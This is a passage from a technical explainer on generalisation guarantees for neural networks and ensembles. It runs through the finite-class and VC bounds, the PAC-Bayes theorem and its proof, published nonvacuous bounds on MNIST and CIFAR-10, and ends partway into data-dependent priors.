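# Nonvacuous generalisation guarantees for neural-network ensembles and what they require

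## What a generalisation guarantee says, and when it is vacuous

A generalisation guarantee is a proved upper limit on the error a trained model will make on new data, holding with a stated probability. Guarantees are needed because a model's performance on its training data is weak evidence of how it will perform on new data. A model with enough freedom can memorise its training examples and still fail on the next one. Neural networks have that freedom because they contain adjustable numbers (parameters, or weights), often millions or far more, which training sets so that the network's answers fit the examples. Statistical learning theory has supplied guarantees for simpler models since the work of Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971. For modern networks, the same theorems typically give a limit such as "at most 1,490% error", which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. A few methods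 do better, and some of them also work for an ensemble, a group of networks that predicts together.

Suppose the task is to sort images of handwritten digits into ten classes. The theory assumes that images and their correct labels come from one fixed but unknown probability distribution, the data distribution, and that a sample is a set of n independent draws from it. The risk R of a model, or its true error, is its expected loss on a new example from that distribution. For classification, this is the probability of a wrong label. Nobody can compute R, because the distribution is unknown. The empirical risk R̂ is the average loss on a given sample, which for classification is the fraction of examples the model labels wrongly. The generalisation gap is the risk minus the empirical risk on the training sample.

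A model with a small gap can still be bad, because guessing labels at random gives almost no gap but a risk of 90% on ten equally common classes. A user wants a limit on R itself, and the usual way to get one is to measure R̂ and then prove a limit on the gap.

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives an example of how large the gap can get. The task is to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The training sample contains n draws from 2n students, and the models are all tables that assign "even" or "odd" to each ID. One of these tables fits the sample perfectly, so R̂ is zero. But at least half of the students never appeared in the sample, and for them the table's entries are no better than random guesses. The risk is therefore at least one quarter, however large n is.

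### Reading a bound term by term

If a single model is fixed before anyone looks at the data, each example in the sample is like a flip of a biased coin that lands "wrong" with probability R, and R̂ is the observed share of "wrong" flips. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, the probability that R̂ falls short of R by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

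Training breaks this argument, because training picks the model after seeing the sample, and picks it for doing well there. The simplest repair is to cover every model that training could have picked. Let H be the class of available models and |H| their number. Allow each model only a δ/|H| chance of looking too good. The chance that any of them looks too good is then at most the sum of these, which is δ. This step is the union bound, and it gives the finite-class bound: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every model h in H satisfies

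R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

This is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound. The left side is the unknown risk, and the right side is the error rate on the training sample plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows and rises with the number of models in H. The inequality holds for every model h in H, so it covers whichever model training returns. For the same reason, H must be fixed before the data arrive.

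δ is easy to misread. It is the probability, over the draw of the sample, that the inequality fails. If a thousand teams each drew their own sample and computed the bound with δ = 0.05, on average at most fifty of them would end up with a false one, and none of the fifty could tell from its own data. So δ is not the share of new examples that the model gets wrong. Nor is it the probability that the risk exceeds the particular number a team has just computed, since the risk and that number are by then both fixed. It also puts no limit on how badly a failed bound fails. Seldin recommends reading the inequality from the other side: R is a constant, R̂ is the random quantity, and with probability at least 1 − δ the measured error does not underestimate the true one by more than the added term.

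Demanding higher confidence loosens the bound only slightly, because δ enters through a logarithm. Reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises ln(1/δ) from 3.0 to 13.8. The ln|H| term loosens the bound more.

A network with 1.2 million parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, has 38.4 million bits, so H contains 2 to the power 38.4 million networks and ln|H| is about 26.6 million. The training set of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has n = 60,000 examples. With 2n = 120,000, the added term is √(26.6 million / 120,000), or about 14.9, which is 1,490 percentage points. Even for a network with no training errors, the guarantee is only that its error is at most 1,490%. Bringing the term below 100% would require more than 13 million examples or, with 60,000 examples, a class of networks with no more than about 5,400 parameters of 32 bits each.

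### Why a finer count of the class does not help

Counting bit patterns is crude because many parameter settings give identical answers on the sample. The classical refinement counts the distinct sets of answers instead. There are 2^m ways to label m points with two possible labels. A class shatters a set of m points if, for every one of those labellings, it contains a model that produces it. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. It is three for straight lines dividing a plane. The VC dimension can differ greatly from the number of parameters. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that the rule "take the sign of sin(ax)" has one parameter, a, and infinite VC dimension, because a sine wave of high enough frequency can match any labelling of suitably placed points.

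A PAC bound also exists for infinite classes if their VC dimension d is finite, with d roughly taking the place of ln|H|. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) gives an explicit version in which the added term is √( (8/n)·(d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)) ), and a linear classifier on p inputs has d = p + 1. A linear two-class model for MNIST images, one of the simplest models in use, has 784 inputs, one per pixel, so d = 785. With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 79 percentage points.

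VC bounds are much worse for neural networks. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) studied networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. They proved that the VC dimension of such a network with W weights in L layers is at most of order W·L·log W, and they constructed networks that come close to this limit. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) calculated an upper limit of 121 million for a network with three hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters, trained on 55,000 examples. The true VC dimension is also too large to give a useful bound, because a network's VC dimension is typically at least the number of its parameters. Dziugaite and Roy note that on MNIST, 72 units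 in a fully connected first layer are enough to make such bounds vacuous.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether training only reaches a small and simple part of the class by replacing the training images' labels with random ones. They trained an image network of about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using the same procedure for true and random labels. The network fitted 100% of the training labels in both cases. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78%, about chance, after training on random ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

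A bound on the gap that depends only on the class of networks and on n has the same value for both CIFAR-10 runs. The gap was about 90 points with random labels, so a valid bound must be at least that large, even for the run with true labels, where the observed gap was only about 14. Any bound that treats the whole class alike has this problem, even if it uses the actual inputs. Zhang and colleagues observe that Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can match coin-flip labels on the images at hand, should be close to its maximum of 1 for these networks, because the networks match such labels almost perfectly.

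None of this is evidence that networks generalise badly. A classical guarantee must hold for every possible data distribution at once, including the one with random labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, stress that a simple class is necessary for such a guarantee but not for successful generalisation. A complex class may work well on the kinds of data that occur in practice. The random-label experiment does establish that a useful bound must draw on something more specific, such as the network that training found or how the real labels relate to the images.

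Researchers disagree about how much more specific a guarantee must be. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, looked at bounds that replace the parameter count with measures of how large the trained weights are. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST samples of increasing size. When each update used one example, the test error fell as the sample grew, but the bounds rose. The bounds behaved better with larger batches. Their theoretical result is harder to avoid. They constructed learning problems in which every model that training produces has a small test error ε, removed all other models from the class, and proved that a two-sided bound covering the remaining models together is still no better than 1 − ε. They argue that the learned boundaries between classes are simple at large scale but have fine irregularities,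 which are enough to make a guarantee that must hold for all the models simultaneously vacuous. These constructed cases show that shrinking the class does not always fix a bound, but they leave open what happens on a given real dataset.

### Below 100%, and better than guessing

A bound is vacuous if it is at least as high as the largest value the loss can take, and nonvacuous otherwise. For classification, that value is 100% error. The 1,490% bound above is vacuous, and so is a bound of exactly 100%, because we know without any data that both hold.

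A bound can be nonvacuous without showing that a model beats guessing. On ten equally common classes, blind guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so a nonvacuous bound of 94% error does not rule out a model that is worse than guessing. Seldin's table of student IDs is a more extreme example. There are 2^(2n) possible tables, so ln|H| is 2n·ln 2, and the added term is √(ln 2), about 0.83, whatever the sample size, plus a small amount for δ. A table that memorised its sample and learned nothing else therefore has a nonvacuous bound of about 83% error, on a task where flipping a coin gives 50% error.

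So a bound should be reported alongside the error of the best trivial rule. This equals the error of guessing when the classes are equally common, but it can be much lower when they are not. For example, if 97% of messages are legitimate, a filter that passes everything has 3% error, so a proved limit of 10% on a filter's error is no evidence that it works.

### The held-out bound

There is an easy way to get a good guarantee for almost any network. Set some examples aside, let them play no part in training or in choosing the model, and count the finished network's mistakes on them. With respect to these examples the network is a single model fixed in advance. |H| is 1, ln|H| is zero, and the finite-class bound shrinks back to Hoeffding's inequality for one model:

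R ≤ R̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of held-out examples and R̂ is the error rate on them. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 1.2 percentage points, so a network that errs on 2% of them has a risk of at most 3.2%, with 95% confidence. The term grows to 3.9 points with 1,000 examples and 12 with 100. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters. Hoeffding's inequality is also somewhat loose when errors are rare. Dziugaite and Roy used a sharper inequality of the same kind on 10,000 test images, for networks with error rates between 1% and 2%, and added only about half a point.

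A bound computed from the training data should be judged against the bound that a modest number of fresh examples would give, and most are much looser.

The most obvious drawback of a held-out bound is that the examples used to compute it cannot also be used for learning. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) identifies this as the main problem with such bounds, because the model may suffer when examples are scarce. Holding out 10,000 of a million labelled images is a small loss, but holding out some of a few hundred expert-labelled cases is a serious one, and *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) notes that safety datasets are often that small. Bounds computed from the training sample avoid this problem but are usually loose.

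The examples also have to be fresh. The guarantee fails if copies of test items slip into the training data, or if any choice depends on the test results. If a developer tries a nearest-neighbour method and a neural network on the same test set and keeps whichever did better, the winner's score on that set is too optimistic. As Seldin puts it, what matters is how one uses a dataset, not what one calls it. The bound can account for such comparisons if the number of models compared is known. After a comparison of 1,000 finished models on the same 10,000 examples, the finite-class bound applies with |H| = 1,000, and the added term rises only from 1.2 to 2.2 points. Unrecorded comparisons are the more serious problem because they can't be counted. The extreme case is applying the one-model formula to the training sample itself, where the inequality is no longer a guarantee.

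Finally, the held-out bound certifies one finished network and depends only on an error count and a sample size. It does not explain why training succeeded or indicate whether the next network, trained the same way, will do as well. This may not matter to someone who only needs to know whether a given model is safe to use, but anyone who wants to understand why large networks generalise, or to use every example for training, needs a different kind of bound. The main candidate is the PAC-Bayes theorem, which replaces the count of models with a measure of how far training has moved from a starting point fixed in advance.

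### Ensembles and votes

A deep ensemble combines several networks that have the same architecture (arrangement of layers and connections) but are trained separately. Each network usually starts from different random weights, so the members end up with different parameters and make somewhat different mistakes.

Ensembles commonly combine their members' predictions in one of two ways. Averaging takes the mean of the members' probabilities for each class and predicts the class with the highest mean. In a majority vote, each member votes for one class, and the ensemble predicts the class with the largest total weight, with equal or unequal weights for the members. The two methods can disagree. Suppose three members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, with "dog" as the only alternative. Averaging predicts "cat", with a mean probability of 0.57, but an equally weighted vote predicts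 "dog" by two to one.

Combining networks helps because their mistakes can cancel. Suppose three networks are each wrong on 10% of images. With two classes and equal weights, the vote is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong together. If their errors are independent, that happens on 2.8% of images, so the vote makes fewer than a third as many mistakes as any one member. If all three fail on exactly the same images, the vote is still wrong on 10%, no better than a single network. Real ensembles tend to lie in between, since some images are hard for every member. With more than two classes, the vote can also be right when most members are wrong, because their wrong answers may be spread over different classes. For example, if two of five members choose the correct class and the other three each choose a different wrong class, the correct class wins.

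In each of the three-network cases, every member has an error rate of 10%. The cases differ in how often the members are wrong on the same image, which cannot be determined from their individual error rates.

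## The PAC-Bayes bound and the first nonvacuous results for deep networks

The finite-class bound divides the failure probability δ equally among the models, so ln|H| appears in the bound for each one. An unequal division is also valid if it is fixed before the data are seen. If model h receives the share P(h), and the shares add up to 1, the union bound still works and ln|H| becomes ln(1/P(h)), which is small for models judged promising in advance. This does not help with continuous weights, because any single setting of the weights has probability zero under a smooth distribution, which makes the term infinite. PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester started in the late 1990s, avoids this by bounding the average risk over a probability distribution of models.

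### The theorem

The theorem involves two distributions over models. One fixes the prior P before seeing the data used to compute the bound, and can choose any posterior Q afterwards, usually by training. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but P need not express anyone's beliefs, and Q need not follow from P by any formula. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) describes the prior simply as a reference distribution. A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose, but the bound still holds.

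The guarantee covers the Gibbs classifier, which draws a fresh model from Q for every prediction, so the same image may get different labels if it is submitted twice. The classifier's risk R(Q) is the average risk of models drawn from Q, and its empirical risk R̂(Q) is their average error rate on the sample.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior Q is from the prior P. It is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q, and it is zero when Q equals P. If P is uniform over a finite class and Q puts all its weight on one model, the divergence equals ln|H|, the term in the finite-class bound. If Q spreads its weight evenly over N of the models, the divergence falls to ln(|H|/N). So a posterior that covers many models has a smaller KL divergence than one that concentrates on a few.

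Comparing the two error rates requires a version of the same quantity for coin flips, written in small letters:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

It has a concrete meaning. If a coin lands "wrong" with probability p, the chance of seeing a share q of "wrong" in n flips is roughly e^(−n·kl(q‖p)). The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every posterior Q satisfies

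kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

Below, K stands for the right side of the inequality. The inequality limits how far the true risk can lie from the measured one, and the bound is the largest value of R(Q) that satisfies it. Because the inequality holds for all Q at once, training may search for the Q with the smallest bound, using the same examples that the bound is computed on.

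*A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) recounts that Langford and Seeger proved the theorem in this kl form in 2001, with n in place of 2√n. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, replaced the n with 2√n. This roughly halves a logarithm, which has little effect on the numerical bound but a larger effect on the confidence. In Maurer's illustration with 10,000 examples, the failure probability for the same bound drops from 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 10,000. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, calls the result very central to the theory because many other PAC-Bayes bounds follow from it.

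### The proof, and where each requirement enters

For each model h, let Δ(h) = n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)), which is large when the empirical risk R̂(h) is far from the true risk R(h). But Q depends on the sample, so training may have steered Q towards exactly the models with large Δ(h).

The proof therefore starts with a change of measure, which trades an average over Q for an average over P. For any Q,

average of Δ under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln( average of e^Δ under P )

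This follows from rewriting the average of e^Δ under P as the average of e^Δ·P(h)/Q(h) under Q, then applying Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Since kl is convex, n·kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) is no larger than the average of Δ under Q, so it has the same limit. The left side involves the average error of models drawn from Q, so the inequality applies to randomised prediction and not to any one of those models. If Q is concentrated on a single network while P is smooth, KL(Q‖P) is infinite and the inequality is useless.

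The remaining quantity, the average of e^Δ under P, does not depend on Q. If a model h is chosen without looking at the sample, its mistakes are like coin flips with bias R(h), so a share q of mistakes has probability of roughly e^(−n·kl(q‖R(h))). Multiplying by e^Δ cancels that factor, whatever R(h) is. Maurer proves that the average of e^Δ over all possible samples, its exponential moment, is at most 2√n for n ≥ 8. This step requires the examples to be independent draws from one distribution, because otherwise the coin-flip probabilities are wrong. The loss must also lie between 0 and 1. Maurer shows that for any such loss the average is no larger than for a coin flip with the same mean.

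The limit of 2√n for each model also holds for the average over P, because we can average over models and samples in either order as long as P is the same for every sample. So P must not depend on the data. Someone who chose P after seeing the sample could concentrate it on the model with the largest Δ, and the limit would fail.

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with a mean of at most 2√n exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the logarithm in the change of measure is at most ln(2√n/δ), and dividing by n gives the theorem. Whether the logarithm satisfies this bound depends only on P and the sample, so the theorem's inequality holds for every Q simultaneously.

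### A worked example

Suppose n = 60,000, the Gibbs classifier is wrong on 3% of the training sample, the KL divergence is 5,000 nats and δ = 0.05. Then ln(2√n/δ) is 9.2, and K = 5,009/60,000 = 0.0835. The next step, called inverting the kl, is to find the largest risk p for which kl(0.03‖p) ≤ 0.0835. There is no closed formula for p, but a computer finds it quickly because kl(0.03‖p) rises steadily as p moves above 3%. It is 0.037 at p = 10% and 0.130 at p = 20%, and it reaches 0.0835 at 15.4%. The classifier's risk is therefore at most 15.4%, with 95% confidence.

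A simpler but weaker version uses Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², which turns the theorem into

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √(K/2)

The square-root form looks like the finite-class bound, with KL(Q‖P) in place of ln|H|. In the example it gives 3% + 20.4% = 23.4%, eight points higher than the inversion. The difference is greater when training errors are rarer. With none, the inversion would give 8.0% and the square-root form 20.4%.

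Almost all of K comes from the KL divergence. If the divergence were zero, the bound in the example would be about 3.3%. If it were more than about 33,500 nats, the bound would exceed 50%, the error rate of random guessing between two equally common classes. For comparison, ln|H| for the network of 1.2 million 32-bit parameters was 26.6 million. A useful guarantee for such a network requires a posterior that makes few errors and lies within a few thousand nats of a distribution chosen before training.

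### From description length to a two-unit network

The idea of limiting the information in a network's weights predates the PAC-Bayes theorem. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, argued that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the output vectors of the training cases. They reduced the information in each weight by adding Gaussian noise, and adjusted the amount of noise during training. Their method minimised the squared error plus the KL divergence between a posterior and a prior over the weights, which is close to minimising a PAC-Bayes bound. Dziugaite and Roy note that the networks had only four hidden units and were trained on only several hundred examples, and that Hinton and van Camp computed no numerical guarantee.

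Langford and Caruana (2001), in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, computed a nonvacuous PAC-Bayes bound for networks with two hidden units. They trained each network in the ordinary way, then measured how much each weight could change before the training error rose by more than, for example, one percentage point. The posterior was a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with more noise on the weights that could change more, and the prior was a Gaussian centred on zero. The bound improved on the best bounds for networks with fixed weights by two to three orders of magnitude.

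Dziugaite and Roy explain that this method fails for large networks. When a network has far more weights than it needs, changing one weight at a time often has a negligible effect on the training error, even if many weights matter jointly, so the test cannot identify which ones do.

### Training on the bound itself

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) replaced the one-at-a-time test with gradient descent on the bound. Their task was a two-class version of MNIST, with digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, and 55,000 training images. They first trained each network in the usual way for 20 passes over the data, which brought training error to 0.2% or less. The rest of the procedure, including the gradient descent on the bound, was new at this scale.

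The posterior Q is a Gaussian in which the weights are independent, each with its own mean and variance. Its means start at the trained network's weights. The prior P is also a Gaussian, with the same variance λ for every weight, centred on the network's random initial weights. This centre is valid because the initial weights do not depend on the data. Dziugaite and Roy found that it gave much better bounds than centring the prior on zero.

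They attribute the improvement to symmetry. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the predictions. A prior centred on zero gives every ordering the same probability, so concentrating the posterior on one of them increases the KL divergence, by up to ln(600!), or about 3,240 nats, for a layer of 600 units. The random initialisation already determines an ordering, and training is unlikely to change it much, so a prior centred there should avoid most of this increase.

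The best value of λ differs between networks, but the theorem requires choosing λ before seeing the data. Dziugaite and Roy therefore used a union bound over a list of possible values, each 1% smaller than the last, and gave the j-th value a share 6/(π²j²) of the failure probability. These shares sum to 1 over the infinite list. At the value where their search began, this adds about 12 nats, which is trivial beside a KL divergence of thousands. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues similarly note that using their bound to choose among even 42 million combinations of training settings would hardly change the result, because the added term is only the logarithm of the number of combinations.

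Dziugaite and Roy minimised the square-root form of the bound, which has a simple formula. A tiny change in the weights usually changes no labels, so the error count gives gradient descent no direction to follow. They therefore replaced it with the logistic loss, a smooth function that is never below the error count. At each step they drew one network at random from Q, computed the gradient for that network, and adjusted the means, the variances and λ. They ran 200,000 steps, each using the whole training set.

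Dziugaite and Roy then went back to the actual error rate and the kl inversion to compute the guarantee. R̂(Q) is an average over infinitely many networks, so it cannot be calculated exactly. They instead drew 150,000 networks from Q, measured their average error on the training set, and used the kl inequality for coin flips to get an upper limit on R̂(Q), which added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. This limit can fail with probability 0.01 over the draws, and the PAC-Bayes bound can fail with probability 0.025 over the data, so the final guarantee holds with probability 0.965.

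| Hidden layers | Parameters | Test error, ordinary network | Test error, randomised network | KL divergence (nats) | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 of 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 2 of 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 2 of 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 2 of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
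| 3 of 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 1 of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

All six bounds on true labels are well below the 50% error of guessing, although the networks have 6 to 43 times as many parameters as training images. Dziugaite and Roy believed these to be the first nonvacuous bounds computed for trained networks in this regime. The bounds depend only weakly on network size. The number of parameters rises sevenfold from the smallest network to the largest, but the KL divergence rises by about half and the bound by five percentage points.

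The PAC-Bayes bound takes different values for true and random labels, as the last row of the table illustrates, unlike the class-wide bounds that the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues ruled out. For almost identical networks, the KL divergence was 39 times larger with random labels, and the bound was vacuous, as it should be when the true error is 50%. The bound could still have been tighter, because a posterior that stayed at the prior would have had an error of about 50% and a KL divergence near zero, giving a bound of about 50%. The optimisation did not find this posterior. Dziugaite and Roy remark that the randomised network's training error should ideally have risen to nearly 50%, but it rose only to 11%.

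These bounds are still loose. A held-out set gave limits of around 3%, five to seven times lower. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 100 fresh images would typically be enough to match the 16.1% bound. The bound also applies to the randomised network, which makes about twice as many errors as the ordinary one. The ordinary network lies closer to the centre of the posterior than a typical draw, but the theorem gives no separate guarantee for it. Getting a guarantee for a single fixed classifier takes further work.

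The experiment did establish that a bound computed from the training data alone can guarantee better-than-chance accuracy for a network with millions of parameters, which had been in doubt.

### Why flat regions lower the KL term

With Gaussian distributions, the KL divergence is a sum over the weights. If a weight has prior mean m₀ and variance λ, and posterior mean m and variance s, it contributes

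½ · [ (m − m₀)²/λ + s/λ − 1 − ln(s/λ) ]

The part with (m − m₀)² grows as training moves the weight away from its starting value. The rest is zero when s = λ and grows as the posterior becomes narrower than the prior. Moving a weight by one prior standard deviation adds half a nat to the KL divergence. Making the posterior standard deviation a tenth of the prior's adds 1.8 nats, even if the mean has not moved. If all 1.2 million weights of a network had posteriors this narrow, the total would be over 2 million nats and the bound would be vacuous.

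This is why it matters whether the network sits in a flat region of low error, where the weights can vary widely with little effect on the error, or in a sharp one, where small changes increase it greatly. In a flat region the posterior can stay nearly as wide as the prior while keeping the error low. In a sharp region it must either become narrow, which increases the KL divergence, or remain wide, which increases the error. For the network with three hidden layers in the table, the KL divergence is 0.0066 nats per weight, so the posterior for most weights must be almost as wide as the prior.

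In terms of Hinton and van Camp's measure of information, describing a point in a sharp region takes many digits per weight, while a few are enough in a flat region. A KL divergence of 5,000 nats is about 7,200 bits, whereas writing down 1.2 million weights in full takes 38 million bits.

Dziugaite and Roy began with the working hypothesis that gradient descent finds good solutions only when a relatively large volume of nearly equally good solutions surrounds them. Their results support part of this, because the bounds could not have come out below 50% in all six cases unless such a volume existed near each trained network. But the experiments used one easy dataset and fully connected networks, and the posterior came from a separate optimisation that deliberately widened it. The results therefore do not establish that ordinary training tends to reach flat regions, or that flatness explains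 why networks generalise. Dziugaite and Roy leave that as an open question.

A flat region gives a good bound only if it is also close to the prior's centre; otherwise the distance term dominates. The KL divergence also depends on how the network is parametrised. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights in one layer by 10 and dividing those in the next layer by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but it changes the distance from the prior's centre and the widths of the flat region. The theorem would also hold with the KL divergence between distributions over functions, which is never larger than the divergence between the corresponding distributions over weights. Nobody knows how to compute the function version for a large network, so the published bounds are probably looser than necessary, by an unknown amount. The Gaussian posterior loosens them further because its weights vary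 independently. Where good settings require two weights to move together, the posterior has to be narrow in both.

### Better formulas for training

A better approximation to the kl inversion can lead training to a better posterior, but it cannot improve the bound for a given posterior, because that bound already uses the exact inversion. Gradient descent needs a formula for the bound. If that formula overstates how much the bound increases as the posterior moves away from the prior, training stops too close to the prior and leaves too many errors.

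Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari (2019), in *PAC-Bayes with Backprop*, replaced Pinsker's inequality with a refined version, kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p) for q < p, which is stronger when p is below one quarter. Solving it for the risk gives

R(Q) ≤ ( √(R̂(Q) + K/2) + √(K/2) )²

In the worked example this gives 22.3%, a modest improvement on 23.4%. The refinement matters more when both the error and K are small.

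Rivasplata and colleagues reported much better results. On two-class MNIST they gave a bound of 2.2%, against 20.1% for Dziugaite and Roy, with a test error of 1.5%. On the ten-class task they gave 2.3%, also with a prior centred on random starting weights. These figures are hard to reconcile with later work. With 50,000 examples, a bound of 2.3% requires a KL divergence of at most about 1,150 nats, even for a classifier with no training errors. If the training error was near the test error of 1.4%, the limit falls to about 100 nats. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, a group that includes two of the same researchers, later trained similar networks on the ten-class task with the same formula and the same kind of prior. Their fully connected network had a KL divergence of about 8,300 nats, a bound of 31.6% and a test error of 9.2%. Their convolutional network, which applies the same small filters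 across the whole image, had a bound of 21.7% and a test error of 5.1%. The later figures come with a fuller account and agree with other groups' results, so they are safer to rely on. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did reach bounds of around 2% to 3%, but with priors learned from half of the training data.

In their experiments on the fully connected network, training on the square-root form gave a bound of 33.0% and a test error of 14.1%. Training on the refined form gave a bound of 31.6% and a test error of 9.2%. The refined form therefore mainly made the classifier more accurate, with about the same guarantee.

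Even the better classifier has a higher test error than the same network trained in the ordinary way, which reached 1.5%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues observe that the KL term tends to dominate the training objective, so the posterior often cannot move far from the prior. Reducing the weight on that term lets the network learn more but loosens the bound. When they cut the weight to a small fraction for the convolutional network, the test error fell from 5.1% to 3.1% while the bound rose from 21.7% to 28.2%.

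### Bounds on CIFAR-10 without a learned prior

MNIST is an easy dataset, and for several years nobody had a comparable result on anything harder without learning the prior from data. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, set out to improve the training objective further. They proved two new closed formulas. The simpler is

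R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + K + √(2·R̂(Q)·K)

which gives 18.4% in the worked example, about halfway between the refined formula and the exact 15.4%. The other multiplies K by 1 − R̂(Q) in the refined formula, which makes it tighter everywhere, most noticeably when the empirical risk is large. No formula wins throughout: over a large range of values the old square-root form is still the tightest.

They also showed how to minimise the exact bound p by gradient descent, even though p has no closed expression. The bound satisfies kl(R̂‖p) = K, and differentiating both sides of this equation gives how p changes with R̂ and K. Germain and colleagues had used a special case of this method in 2009, but later work on neural networks seems to have overlooked it.

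Their remaining change concerns the loss. Earlier methods trained on a smooth substitute for the error rate, usually the cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class) capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The substitute does little harm in ordinary training, because both losses tend to be small together. In a PAC-Bayes bound the size of the loss also matters, because it determines how much KL divergence is worth accepting for a given reduction in error. The two losses were roughly proportional on MNIST, so García-Pérez and colleagues estimated their ratio during training and used it to convert one into the other.

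On ten-class MNIST, the gains are smaller than they first appear. With the substitute loss, the refined formula of Rivasplata and colleagues gave a bound of 42.5% and the new simple formula gave 33.5%. With the corrected loss and the exact gradient, the bound averaged 32.5%. But Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already reached 31.6% with the refined formula and a network of the same shape, after searching over training settings. When García-Pérez and colleagues added a weight on the KL term and tuned it, all three objectives they compared ended at 31.5%. They had predicted this because the right weight can make up for a biased formula. On this task, the new objective helps mainly by needing less tuning.

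On CIFAR-10, the new methods turned vacuous bounds into bounds better than guessing, which is wrong 90% of the time. García-Pérez and colleagues trained small convolutional networks, and their best bounds on the error rate were 73.8% for a four-layer network with 9,946 parameters, 75.8% for a four-layer network with 315,722, and 75.6% for a five-layer network with 12,266. For the five-layer network, only the exact gradient gave a bound below 90%; the refined formula and the new simple formula did not. The published version, *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks* (2026), describes these as the first bounds on the error rate of neural networks on CIFAR-10 that do not depend on a data-dependent prior.

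The networks with these guarantees are inaccurate. In the best case the randomised classifier was wrong on up to 59% of its training images, whereas an ordinary nine-layer network in Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' experiments had a test error of about 19%. With larger networks the optimisation left the posterior equal to the prior, because any move away from it raised the KL term of the bound by more than it lowered the training-error term. The KL divergence was then zero and the bound was vacuous.

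García-Pérez and colleagues take this as evidence of a basic weakness in the method. They argue that the KL term grows with the number of weights, while the number of directions in which the weights need to vary is much smaller, and that this mismatch gets worse as networks get deeper. They think it very unlikely that PAC-Bayes theory in its current state will explain why deep learning works. Dziugaite and Roy's MNIST results only partly fit this picture, because the KL divergence rose by half while the number of weights rose sevenfold. But on MNIST a network could reach a low error while staying close to its starting point. On CIFAR-10 no one has found a posterior that is both accurate and close to a random starting point, and without one even an exact version of the bound cannot be small.

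## Priors learned from part of the data

Random weights hold no information about the task, so if the prior is centred on them, everything the network learns adds to the KL divergence. For Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' fully connected network, the divergence is 8,300 nats and accounts for about two thirds of the 31.6% bound on MNIST. Centring the prior on an already trained network can reduce the divergence, because the posterior can then be accurate without moving far from the prior.

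### Splitting the sample

A data-dependent prior may depend on any examples except those used to compute the empirical risk. According to *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Ambroladze and colleagues were the first to use such a prior, in 2007. They split the sample into two parts, learned the prior from the first, and computed the bound on the second.

Suppose the first part has m of the n examples. Write P₁ for the prior learned from it and R̂₂ for the error rate on the other n − m examples. The theorem then reads, as *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) gives it in slightly different notation,

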